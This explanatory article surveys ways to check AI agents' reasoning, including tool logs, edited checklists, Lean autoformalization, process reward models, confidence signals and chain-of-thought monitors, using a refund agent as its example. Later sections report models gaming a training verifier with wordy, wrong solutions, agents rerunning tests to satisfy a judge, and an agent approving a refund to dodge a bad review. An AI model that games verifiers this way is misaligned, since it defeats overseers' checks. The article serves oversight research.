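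To decide a refund, an agent often needs only a calculation, such as checking that 33 is more than 30, rather than a proof. But suppose the shop asks whether a new refund rule could ever cost more than the old one. The agent runs code on 1,000 past orders, finds no case where it does, and writes that it never will. The code's output is correct, but it supports a claim only about those 1,000 orders.

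### What a cited tool result proves

Suppose a manager reads in the agent's reasoning, "The order system shows delivery on 3 November, so the request is too late." The model could have invented this lookup, even though mentioning the order system makes the step look verified. The manager should look for the call in the harness's log, because ordinary code, not the model, writes that log.

If the log contains the call and the date, she knows what the order system returned. She still has to confirm that the agent looked up the right order and that the refusal follows from the date. Even then, a remark elsewhere in the record may have influenced the decision, and neither the log nor the citation would show it. She could test for that by running the agent on paired orders, one with the remark and one without.

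## Having a program act on the intermediate result

A remark in an order record can sway a refund decision without appearing in the agent's reasoning. To reduce this risk, the shop could have the agent only enter the delivery date and the request date in a form, and have ordinary code apply the 30-day rule to them. The remark could then affect the refund only by changing an entry on the form, which the shop can check against the record.

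Many systems have the model write a checklist, a database query or a trace of a program's execution before it makes a decision. Often the model then reads its own checklist and writes the decision itself, rather than having code compute it. A person who corrects an entry in the checklist expects the decision to change accordingly.

### Editing the intermediate result

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested that expectation on 12 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families. They chose four tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate structure into the answer, so each edit implies exactly one new answer:

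- In RiceChem, the model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking six to eight rubric items true or false. The grade is the number of true items.
- In AVeriTeC, it answers up to seven yes-or-no questions about a claim and then gives a verdict of supported or refuted.
- In TabFact, it writes a query that tests a statement against a table and then gives the query's result.
- In CRUXEval, it traces the variables in a short Python function and then gives the function's output.

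The researchers introduced an error into the model's structure if it was right, and replaced it with the correct structure if it was wrong. They left the original problem in the prompt and put the edited structure at the start of the model's reply, so the model only had to write the final answer.

Let C(m) be the answer that the rule gives for a structure m. The first measure is the share of cases in which the model's original answer y agrees with its own structure:

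y = C(m)

The second is the share in which this holds and the new answer y\* also agrees with the edited structure m\*:

y = C(m) and y\* = C(m\*)

A model that ignores its checklist and answers directly from the problem can do well on the first measure if the checklist and the answer are both right, but it will fail the second.

Suppose a model grades a student's explanation of why ice floats, using three items worth a point each:

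1. Ice is less dense than liquid water: true
2. Water expands when it freezes: true
3. The molecules in ice form an open structure: false

The model writes a grade of 2, which agrees with the rule. A researcher then changes item 2 to false, which makes the correct grade 1. The case counts towards both measures if the model now writes 1, but only towards the first if it writes 2 again. A correction would apply if the model had wrongly marked item 3 true and given a grade of 3. The researcher would change item 3 to false, and the grade should fall to 2.

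If the model grades four students this way, its grades might match its checklists for three of them before the edit and for only one of those three afterwards. The model would then score 0.75 on the first measure and 0.25 on the second.

### How often the answer followed the edit

The table shows the averages over the 12 models.

| Task | Agreement before the edit | Agreement before and after |
|---|---|---|
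| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.23 |

For AVeriTeC, Somov and colleagues give the averages as about 0.72 and 0.49, which match their results without the largest model, Qwen3-235B.

That model had the largest drop, from 0.74 to 0.16 on CRUXEval. A stronger model can work out a function's output from the code, so it depends less on the trace. For example, if a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, an input of 3 gives an intermediate value of 4 and an output of 8. If someone changes the 4 in the trace to 7, the trace implies 14. A model that still answers 8 fails the test, even though 8 is the code's correct output.

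A low score therefore means that editing the structure doesn't control the answer, which can be good or bad. If a manager mistypes a date, the shop is better off if the agent ignores her edit. But if she changes the date because she knows a parcel came ten days later than recorded, the agent needs to follow her edit. On RiceChem, where the model has to add up the items to get the grade, several of the larger models followed the edits fairly reliably. Llama-3.1-70B fell only from 0.70 to 0.64.

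Models generally followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. The experiment's design probably explains part of this difference. The researchers could correct a structure only where the model had got it wrong, so the corrections fell on harder problems, and whatever had misled the model was still in the prompt. Corrections can also be larger. In the paper's two RiceChem examples, the correction changed two items and the introduced error changed one. Whatever the cause, the difference is a problem for human oversight, because reviewers usually edit a checklist to correct it.

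Somov and colleagues switched off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode to make them comparable with the others, so the results describe models that go straight from the structure to the answer. Reasoning about an edited checklist before answering might make a model more or less likely to follow it.

### When a tool computes the answer

Some disagreements are miscounts. For example, Qwen3-8B once marked four of eight rubric items true and gave a grade of 6. To remove such errors, Somov and colleagues gave eight models a tool that applied the rule exactly, so each model only had to copy its structure into the tool call.

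The gap between the two measures then fell below 0.03 in most cases, and on AVeriTeC it was at most 0.03 for every model. The smallest models still had larger gaps on RiceChem, such as 0.26 for Gemma-2-2B. Most of the remaining gaps are clearly small, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the starting gaps in this comparison differ from those in the main results (0.63 versus 0.41 for Qwen3-8B on AVeriTeC).

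Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap arose because models had difficulty applying the rule, though on CRUXEval they attribute the gap to models bypassing the trace. With the tool, the model doesn't have to apply the rule and can't bypass the structure, so this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The tool made decisions follow from the checklist, but it didn't make them more accurate. On AVeriTeC, the models were right 82% of the time on average without a checklist (leaving out Qwen3-235B), 59% when they filled in a checklist and wrote the verdict themselves, and 50% when the tool computed the verdict. The tool also lowered average accuracy on TabFact and CRUXEval and raised it by only a point on RiceChem. Part of the loss may be a form of the tool-use tax, since small models struggle to write a valid call. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, fell from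 52% to 9% on AVeriTeC. Because the tool applies the rule exactly, the model also can't override a wrong checklist to reach the right verdict.

### Stronger prompts and preference training

Somov and colleagues also tried to make the models follow edits without a tool. In one prompt, they warned that someone might have altered the structure and told the model to trust the structure over the original problem. In a stronger version, they called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". The strongest prompt raised Qwen3-32B's score on the second measure from 0.50 to 0.76 on AVeriTeC, but it lowered Qwen3-8B's from 0.31 to 0.21. On RiceChem, it helped Qwen3-8B and hurt Llama-3.1-8B. A developer would have to test such a prompt on each model and task.

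Preference training was more dependable. The researchers trained two models on pairs of answers, rewarding the answer that followed an edit over the one that kept the original decision. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.52 to 0.73 on RiceChem and from 0.30 to 0.37 on CRUXEval. On AVeriTeC, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, but its score on the second measure, which reflects how responsive it is to edits, fell from 0.31 to 0.29.

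### Writing the reasoning as a program

A model can also write its reasoning as a program, which leaves less for it to calculate. *PAL* (2022) prompted models to mix ordinary explanation with Python code and had the Python interpreter compute the answer. For the refund, a model might write:

```
delivered = date(2026, 11, 3)
requested = date(2026, 12, 6)
refund_due = (requested - delivered).days <= 30
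```

The interpreter counts 33 days and returns False. The model never does the subtraction, so it can't write 17 where 27 belongs. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the method solved 72% of the GSM8K problems, more than much larger models of the time. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several methods derived from it. Logic-LM translates a problem into formulas for a logic solver, and MathPrompter writes several programs for one problem and checks whether their results agree.

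*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an interpreter also runs a wrong program exactly as written. If the model types 60 instead of 30, the code approves the refund and raises no error. Comparing several programs would catch an occasional slip like this, but not a misunderstanding they all share.

Code is also a poor fit for some kinds of reasoning, such as weighing a suspect's alibi or deciding whether a customer's photograph shows damage. In *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience*, Lei, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared programs with written reasoning on murder mysteries, two other kinds of story problem, basketball contract rules and meeting schedules. On average, programs did better than written reasoning with DeepSeek-V3 (52.9% against 49.6%) but worse with Gemini 2.5 Flash (60.3% against 69.3%). Lei and colleagues also took procedures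 learned from successful runs and either rewrote them as Python tools or had a model carry them out from a description in words. The Python version did worse in nine of ten comparisons.

A program can run an agent's whole plan. In *Profile-Then-Reason* (Enabe, 2026), the model first writes a sequence of tool calls with rules for handling failures. Ordinary code runs the sequence, a verifier examines the record, and the model repairs the plan only if the verifier finds it unreliable. This method beat ReAct, in which the model reasons again after every result, in 16 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. ReAct was better when the agent had to change its plan substantially as it learned more. A fixed sequence would suit a standard refund, but not a dispute in which each reply raises a new question.

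### Translating steps into logic

A program like the refund code computes an answer. Other systems use software to check whether a written step follows from earlier ones. For this, a model first translates the step into a formal language, a process called autoformalization.

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, used Z3, a program that can determine whether one logical formula follows from others. In their example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and a child qualifies for a benefit if they are under 21 and live with a parent. The model writes that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. VeriCoT translates this as

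age(Charlie, 2023) ≤ 18

The formula doesn't follow from the birth year alone, so a model adds a missing premise, that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. Z3 confirms that the step now follows, and then that Charlie qualifies. If the step had put his age at no more than 15, it wouldn't have followed from these premises.

Most of the reasoning that Feng and colleagues tested, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not pass:

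| Task | Reasoning that passed | Correct answers when it passed | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedical questions | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

A pass was informative for the logic puzzles but added little for the biomedical questions. When Feng and colleagues returned the errors to the model and asked it to revise, its reasoning on the puzzles passed more often (60.1%), but its overall accuracy on them fell slightly, to 74.1%.

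For mathematics, researchers often use Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. *Safe* (2025) turns a step into a Lean theorem and counts the step as correct if a prover can prove it. *HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2025) runs such checks while the model is still reasoning. It translates an important step into Lean, translates it back into English to check that the meaning hasn't changed, and tries to prove both the statement and its opposite. It then tells the model whether the step was proved, disproved or left undecided. With HERMES, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition rose from 50% to 70%, though that is only six more problems out of 30.

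A correct step can be left undecided if the prover fails or the translator produces nothing usable. Many of the undecided steps that Ospanov and colleagues examined were in geometry, where Lean's library of existing results is thin.

Developers can also use formal checks in training. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediates*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model answered 91% of the hard puzzles correctly, but a judging model found both the answer and the reasoning sound in only 22%. When they gave the full reward only if a solver had also verified every step, the figures were 93% and 76%. The model wrote each step as a short record of its premises, rule and conclusion. Asking it for complete Lean proofs worked much less well, because few compiled.

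### What a passed check leaves open

If Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal conclusion follows from the formal assumptions, which is a much stronger guarantee than a judging model's approval. Lean can also verify part of a proof. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) explains that a step without an error is valid even if the proof is unfinished. But Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their solver can't guarantee that the original sentence or the added premises are true. Chen and colleagues note that the verified steps may not cover all of the written reasoning.

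Translation is the least reliable step. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on GPT-5.2 translate 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well-formed, but two judging models rated only 57.7% as faithful to the original. People reviewed all 67 translations that Lean accepted but the judging models did not, and confirmed that 54 were wrong.

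One of these statements was that a set of matrices must contain the identity matrix if it contains the product of any two members and the inverse of each member. The translation was valid Lean, but the claim it expressed was false, because Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the translation but doesn't contain the identity.

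Letting the agent see Lean's error messages raised the share of well-formed translations by 49 percentage points on average, but nearly half of that gain was translations the judges rejected as unfaithful. An agent that revises until the errors stop may end up with a different statement from the one it was given to translate.

Newer models seem to make far fewer of these mistakes. Lean accepted 94.3% of GPT-6 Astra's translations and 96.0% of Claude Opus 5.5's, each from a single attempt. GPT-5.2 then rejected 54 of them as unfaithful, but a review by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found real translation errors in only four of those. The review didn't cover the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, and the models may have seen the textbooks in training.

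Translating a reasoning step can also hide a mistake in it, because the translator may fix the mistake. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) found that *LeanSide*, a system that checks students' proofs, sometimes corrected small mistakes, such as a missing matrix transpose, while translating a step. Several students discovered their mistake by noticing that the system's version differed from theirs. In three cases, students didn't notice that the system had changed their claim, usually because it had proved the new version and marked the step green. A model's incorrect step could likewise pass a check because the translator had corrected it.

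Developers have tried several remedies. *Magenta* (2026) instructs its translator not to repair or replace faulty mathematics. *SymDiag* (2026) translates each step by two routes and compares the results, to help separate translation errors from reasoning errors. *FaithSieve* first splits each step into smaller ones, because a single written step often combines several operations. HERMES compares each translation with the original, and a human audit found that 86% of its translated steps from MATH500 and 80% of those from AIME were faithful.

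The shop's form has the same weakness. If the agent enters 13 November instead of 3 November, the code will correctly count 23 days and pay a refund that isn't due. The shop can prevent this by having the code read the date from the order record. It can't do the same for an entry such as "the item arrived damaged", which someone has to judge from the customer's message and photographs, so if the agent misjudges, the code will still apply the refund rule to a false entry.

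## Scoring steps with a verifier or by confidence

The shop could check a judgment, such as whether an item arrived damaged, by having a second model score it or by using a measure of the agent's own confidence. Either method gives each step a number, and the shop could send low-scoring steps to a person.

### How a process reward model learns

A process reward model takes a problem, the steps so far and the next step, and returns a score for that next step, usually between 0 and 1. People provided the first training labels. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) cites Lightman and colleagues' 2023 work on mathematics as an early success of this approach. Human labeling is expensive because someone who understands the problem has to read every step.

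Later methods, such as Math-Shepherd, produce the labels automatically. They let a model continue from a step K times and count how many continuations reach the known answer:

score = (continuations that reach the right answer) / K

Suppose the refund agent continues ten times from the false step "17 days of November remained". If two continuations correct the mistake and end in a refusal, the step scores 0.2. If nine of ten continuations from "27 days remained" end in a refusal, that step scores 0.9. *SCI-PRM* (2026), a verifier for scientific problems that involve tools, applies a threshold to this score to give each step a yes-or-no label. During the continuations, a judging model also evaluates the choice of tool, the arguments passed to it and the use of its output.

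This method needs no human to read the steps, but the score measures how likely a step is to lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is true. A false side remark scores well if the model then ignores it, as reasoning models do with most of their wrong steps. A true step in a very hard problem can score badly because the model usually goes wrong later. A verifier trained on these scores will tend to make the same mistakes.

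Xu and colleagues avoid both problems by scoring only what fixed rules can check, such as whether a calculation adds up or a quotation appears in its source. Adding these scores to the reward for a correct answer raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on HotpotQA from 57.7% to 60.2%. But passing a check shows only what the rule tests, so a quotation that appears in its source may still be irrelevant.

### From step scores to a verdict

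To accept or reject a whole solution, a system has to combine the step scores. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, describe two common choices, the minimum and the product. Others use the mean. The choice can reverse a verdict, as in this made-up comparison between the miscounted refund and a longer solution with no errors:

| | Miscounted refund, 4 steps | Sound solution, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
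| Step scores | 0.95, 0.20, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.90 each |
| Mean | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.17 | 0.12 |

If the shop accepts solutions scoring above 0.5, the mean accepts the solution with the miscount because its three good steps outweigh the bad one. The minimum rejects that solution and accepts the sound one. The product rejects both, and ranks the solution with the miscount higher, because it shrinks with every step. With the minimum, however, one mistakenly low score is enough to reject a good solution.

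The product is tempting because it looks like the probability that every step is right. It equals that probability only under further conditions, even when each score is accurate. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show this with a coin. Suppose two steps each succeed half the time, so 0.5 is an accurate score for both and the product is 0.25. If both steps succeed on heads, the true chance that both succeed is 0.5. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it is zero. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the chance that both succeed is

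p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, Lin and colleagues found that a step was more likely to succeed if earlier steps had succeeded. Multiplying the steps' average success rates therefore underestimated the reliability of long runs.

The scores also become less reliable on harder problems. Agrawal and colleagues multiplied the step scores from a process reward model and found that the product separated right from wrong solutions reasonably well on MATH500, but many correct solutions to harder competition problems got low scores.

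### Verifiers that write out a judgment

Some verifiers return only a score, while others first write out their own reasoning about the step, which gives them room to redo a calculation. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a verifier of the second kind with a reward that depended only on whether it judged the final answer correctly. The verifier also got better at checking individual steps, although the training included no step labels. A plausible reason is that finding a bad step helps the verifier reject a wrong answer.

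Writing more doesn't help if the error isn't visible in the text. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that analyse data by writing and running code. In one run, the agent reported drawing a 5.5 km risk zone on a map, and the code saved the image without an error. The zone wasn't in the image, but a process reward model marked the step correct. Such models also tended to treat a step as fatal when an agent guessed a column name and got an error message it could have learned from.

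Qiu and colleagues built a verifier, DataPRM, that can run code and inspect files before scoring a step. A correct step scores 1, a step the agent can't recover from scores 0, and a step with a mistake the agent can fix after seeing the error scores 0.5. To test DataPRM, they had Qwen3-235B write several solutions to each question in DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark, and used different verifiers to choose one. The baseline was a majority vote, which takes the most common answer.

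| Method of choosing | Accuracy with 8 solutions | Accuracy with 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 31.3% | 29.1% |
| GenPRM-32B, which writes out its judgment | 33.1% | 34.2% |
| Majority vote | 37.1% | 38.0% |
| DataPRM, 4 billion parameters | 39.8% | 40.9% |

The two general verifiers did worse than a majority vote, so a shop shouldn't assume that a verifier trained on mathematics will work on its refunds. The advantage of running code is less certain. With 16 solutions, a version of DataPRM that could only reason in writing reached 38.9%, and one that could also run code reached 39.8%. With four solutions, the difference was larger (33.8% against 36.7%). On a second benchmark, ScienceAgentBench, DataPRM with 16 solutions solved two more of the 78 tasks than the majority vote did.

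### Choosing among candidate actions

A verifier can also compare several possible next actions before the agent takes one. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, do this with an ordinary language model and no extra training. They ask it for a score but don't use only the score it writes. They read the probability it gives to every possible score and take the average:

R = Σ p(v) × φ(v)

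Here p(v) is the probability that the judge writes the score v, and φ(v) is that score's numerical value. Suppose a judge scores two actions from 1 to 5. It gives scores of 5 and 4 probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for the first action, and 0.9 and 0.1 for the second. It would most likely write 5 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 4.6 and 4.9. Kwok and colleagues use 20 score levels and average the result over repeated runs and separate criteria.

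The method breaks ties, though not always correctly. In one example, two agents had sped up a database query, but only one had properly checked that the output was unchanged. The ordinary judge tied them in 88 of 100 trials and scored the agent that had checked properly higher in the other 12. The averaged score on the 20-level scale was higher for that agent in 77 trials and lower in 23.

Kwok and colleagues had an agent propose several actions at every step and carry out the one a verifier scored highest. On TauBench, a set of customer-service tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate rose from 48.7% with one proposal per step to 54.0% with three and 55.7% with nine. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 49.8% to 51.4% and 54.3% with the same numbers of proposals. Even with nine proposals, the agents still failed more than two-fifths of the tasks on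 each benchmark. A verifier used this way can only choose among the proposed actions, all of which may be wrong.

The verifier also passed over some successful runs when it compared whole runs. GPT-5.5 attempted each task in a newer version of Terminal-Bench five times, with an average success rate of 83.1%. Selecting runs with the verifier raised this to 86.5%, while a perfect selector would have reached 92.1%.

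Kwok and colleagues suggest using the score to track progress during a run. On successful runs, the score tended to rise from step to step, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between score and step number. But the correlation was nearly as high on failed runs (0.77), so a rising score is only weak evidence that a run will succeed.

### Agents that use a computer

Judging how well an agent worked can be harder than judging whether it succeeded. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), Rosset, Sharma and colleagues built a verifier that scores process and outcome separately. An agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login page gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. The verifier, which runs on GPT-5.2, writes a list of criteria from the task alone, then looks for the screenshots most relevant to each criterion.

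Rosset and colleagues tested two sets of runs, and agreement with people was lower on process in both. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which uses the same scale as Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Comparison | Outcome | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier with people, 140 runs | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Verifier with people, another 106 runs | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| People with each other, same 106 runs | 0.53–0.57 | 0.36–0.45 |

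People also agreed with each other less about process, so the verifier's flaws are not the whole explanation. A process score here rates how well the agent handled each part of the task, not whether each written thought was true. Judging written thoughts is probably hard in a similar way, since there is often more than one reasonable way to do something.

In the two sets, the verifier passed only 1% and 8% of the outcomes that people had failed, but it failed about 31% of those that people had passed. When it judged process, it passed 4% and 20% of the cases that people had failed. After annotators saw the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues attribute these changes to failures that the annotators had missed, though some annotators may also have deferred to a confident explanation.

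### Measuring the agent's confidence

Instead of adding a verifier, the shop could look for signs that the agent itself is unsure. *CALIBER* (2026) lists three common signals:

- **Token probabilities.** If the model gave a low probability to the words it wrote, it could easily have written something else.
- **Agreement among samples.** The model answers several times, and the share of matching answers serves as its confidence.
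- **Stated confidence.** The model writes a number, such as "80%".

Confidence scores can mislead because a model can be unsure of its wording but sure of its answer. Lin and colleagues point out that "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. Comparing actions is harder, because whether two tool calls are equivalent depends on their effects. Before reasoning, a model can only estimate whether it is likely to solve the problem, while afterwards it can also estimate whether the particular answer it reached is correct. *CALIBER* trains these two estimates separately.

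A step's tone is another possible signal, but a model may write "clearly" when it is nearly guessing. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measures this mismatch by scoring each step as 1 − |D − C|, where D is how certain the wording sounds and C is an estimate of the model's internal confidence. A step that sounds 95% certain when the model is 50% confident scores 0.55.

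A confidence signal is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 80% of the steps marked 80% are correct. Calibration alone isn't enough to identify the incorrect steps. An agent that succeeds in 66% of its runs and always states 66% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't distinguish successful runs from failed ones. AUROC measures how well a signal makes that distinction.

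Lin and colleagues tested both properties with Qwen2.5-32B, which answered 300 HotpotQA questions as a ReAct agent and estimated its chance of success at every step. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success was 12.5 percentage points. Adjusting the estimates afterward reduced the gap to 2.8 points, but the AUROC stayed at 0.59, not much better than guessing. A formula that used only the step number scored 0.56. The model was underconfident in the middle of the runs and overconfident near the end, when an agent is about to act on its answer, and the overall average doesn't show this change.

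### Training an agent to predict failure

Training can make stated confidence more informative. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to state, at each step, the chance that the whole run would succeed. The reward for a stated confidence c was

1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. The model earns the most on average by stating the true probability. If it succeeds 30% of the time in some situation, always stating 0.3 earns an average of 0.79, while always stating 0.9 earns 0.43.

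On recorded runs, the AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 in TextWorld (another text game), and from 0.46 to 0.85 in WebShop, a simulated online store. But long runs tend to fail, and a formula that used only the step number and output length scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80 respectively, beating the trained agent in ALFWorld and TextWorld. After Hathidara removed the influence of step number and length, the agent's AUROC was still 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, so it had learned more than those two features.

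It had mostly learned which tasks were hard. In live runs in ALFWorld, the agent could recognize from its first step the tasks it would fail, but it had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An agent like this could warn the shop about a complicated dispute but might not flag a simple refund in which it miscounts the days.

Token probabilities became less useful after the same training. Before it, they predicted success better than stated confidence did in all three environments. Afterwards, their AUROC was 0.40 in TextWorld and 0.43 in WebShop, so the model tended to assign higher probabilities to its tokens in runs that failed. Anyone relying on token probabilities would therefore have to test them again after every update to the model.

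### Carrying uncertainty from step to step

An agent that is unsure of a delivery date should also be unsure of the refund that depends on it, even if the subtraction in between is easy. A method called SAUP tries to account for this by combining the uncertainties U₁ to U_N of a run's N steps into

√((1/N) × Σ (WₙUₙ)²)

The weight Wₙ is larger for steps where uncertainty seems to matter more. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that SAUP improved AUROC by up to 20% over looking only at the last step. But SAUP and a related method, UProp, need token probabilities, repeated samples or labelled runs, which companies that rent their model often can't get. A simpler option is to write each confidence estimate into the agent's record, so the agent can use it in later steps.

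More elaborate weighting may not be worth the effort. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) tried a weighting inspired by SAUP in 15 combinations of settings. The weighting beat equal weights in only seven, and no version beat the best simple score in any combination. However, the best simple score was chosen with hindsight, which made it harder to beat, and the study did not reproduce SAUP exactly. In *GRUET* (2026), simple summaries of the uncertainty in each turn could help separate correct from incorrect software repairs by a Qwen3.5 model.

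### When wrong steps are rare

Even a good verifier raises mostly false alarms if nearly all the steps are right. Suppose 2% of an agent's steps are wrong, and a verifier catches 80% of the wrong steps but also flags 5% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 steps:

- 20 are wrong, and the verifier flags 16 of them.
- 980 are right, and the verifier flags 49 of them.

Only 16 of the 65 flagged steps are wrong, or about a quarter. In general, if a share b of the steps is wrong, and the verifier flags a share r of the wrong steps and a share f of the right ones, the share of flags that are correct is

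br / (br + (1 − b)f)

If 20% of the steps were wrong, the same verifier's flags would be correct 80% of the time. So the accuracy of a verifier's flags on a benchmark full of errors can't be assumed to hold for a working agent. In *Reasoning Jury*, a panel of models flagged steps in *Hard2Verify*, and about 80% of its flags were correct, but people had marked 42% of all the steps in that benchmark wrong. If only 2% of steps were wrong and r and f stayed the same, about one flag in ten would be correct. In practice f changes too, and it must have been much lower on the AIME traces, where the panel flagged only 3% of all steps.

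The verifier in the example is still useful. Only four of the 935 steps it doesn't flag are wrong, or 0.4%, compared with 2% of all steps. But it would raise about five false alarms in a run of 100 steps. Five quick recounts would be tolerable, but sending the case to a manager five times would take up a lot of the manager's time, so the right threshold depends on what a flag triggers.

A second verifier could check the flagged steps. If it had the same error rates as the first but made its mistakes independently, it would flag about 13 of the 16 wrong steps and two of the 49 right ones. About 84% of the steps flagged by both would then be wrong, but requiring both flags would miss seven of the 20 errors. If the second verifier made exactly the same mistakes as the first, it would flag all 65 steps again.

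### Blind spots that a model and its verifier share

Independence is hard to get when the agent and the verifier are similar models. Suppose the order record gives the delivery date as 03/11, meaning 3 November, and the customer asks for a refund on 20 November. The agent reads the date as 11 March and refuses. A verifier that reads the date the same way approves the refusal. Asking the agent ten times wouldn't help if it made the same mistake each time, and the perfect agreement between its answers would look like high confidence.

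Repeating a check has the same limit, because averaging removes random variation but leaves any error that the verifier makes every time. Kwok and colleagues raised their verifier's accuracy in comparing pairs of runs from 74.7% to 77.5% by averaging 16 evaluations instead of using one, and most of the gain came from the early evaluations.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to such correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) likewise ranks checks that run code or measure something physical above a verifier that scores steps. In the example, a delivery confirmation from the courier would settle the date, while a third opinion from a similar model might not. Even without outside evidence, a verifier can avoid copying the agent's assumptions.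 Rosset and colleagues had their verifier write its criteria before it was given the run, because otherwise it tailored the criteria to what the agent had done.

### Optimizing against a verifier

A verifier's mistakes matter more when its scores are used as the reward for training a model. Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on math problems, rewarding them for the product of the step scores instead of for correct answers. The model with 1.5 billion parameters then solved 31.2% of GSM8K problems, compared with 71.1% when it was rewarded for correct answers. A model with 7 billion parameters was barely affected (92.0% compared with 92.3%).

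On a set of especially hard problems, the step scores rose quickly during this training while the share of correct answers stayed near zero. That share hardly moved under the other methods either, so its failure to rise doesn't alone prove that the model was exploiting the verifier. Scores from a second process reward model are better evidence, since it gave the model's solutions an average of 0.03, compared with 0.51 from the verifier used in training. The model had learned to write wordy, neatly numbered solutions that raised the training verifier's scores but were still wrong.

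Agents can exploit a verifier through their actions as well. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a reward for repeatedly fixing and retesting code, in which a language model judges whether the agent has done so. An agent could satisfy the judge by running the same test several times without fixing anything. The developers added fixed rules that penalize this. The rules can only subtract from the reward, so an agent can't earn anything by gaming them.

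To fix this, Agrawal and colleagues use the step scores only when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, since correctness then gives the model nothing to learn from. Otherwise, the reward depends on whether the answer is correct. With this rule and a different way of crediting steps, the small model reached 72.1% on GSM8K.

Selecting among many candidates can have a similar effect, even without training. When Qiu and colleagues doubled the number of solutions from 8 to 16, accuracy with the 72-billion-parameter verifier fell, because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that happen to score well. The shop would create the same problem if it let its agent retry until the verifier approved. If the verifier catches 80% of wrong steps and its mistakes are independent, an agent that submits five different wrong justifications for a refund has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting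 at least one approved.

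## Reading the reasoning to approve or stop an action

An agent's reasoning can be useful to the shop even if nobody checks every step. Suppose the refund agent writes, "The customer is threatening a bad review, so I'll approve this one," and then calls the refund tool. That sentence alone is a reason to hold the payment, whether or not the agent counted the days correctly. A monitor is a second system that reads an agent's reasoning or actions and looks for signs like this. It can let the action run, block it, or send it to a person.

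The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests new models before release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Under this definition, a monitor looks for ordinary mistakes as well as unauthorized actions.

Developers are in the best position to do this because they have the raw reasoning. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the layers OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. The shop's monitor would usually have only a summary, which might leave out the sentence about the bad review.

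### Why hard tasks should leave a written record

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organizations, makes the case for reading the reasoning. It gives two reasons a monitor might find something there. A model may habitually write down its intentions, or it may be unable to do the task without writing out its reasoning.

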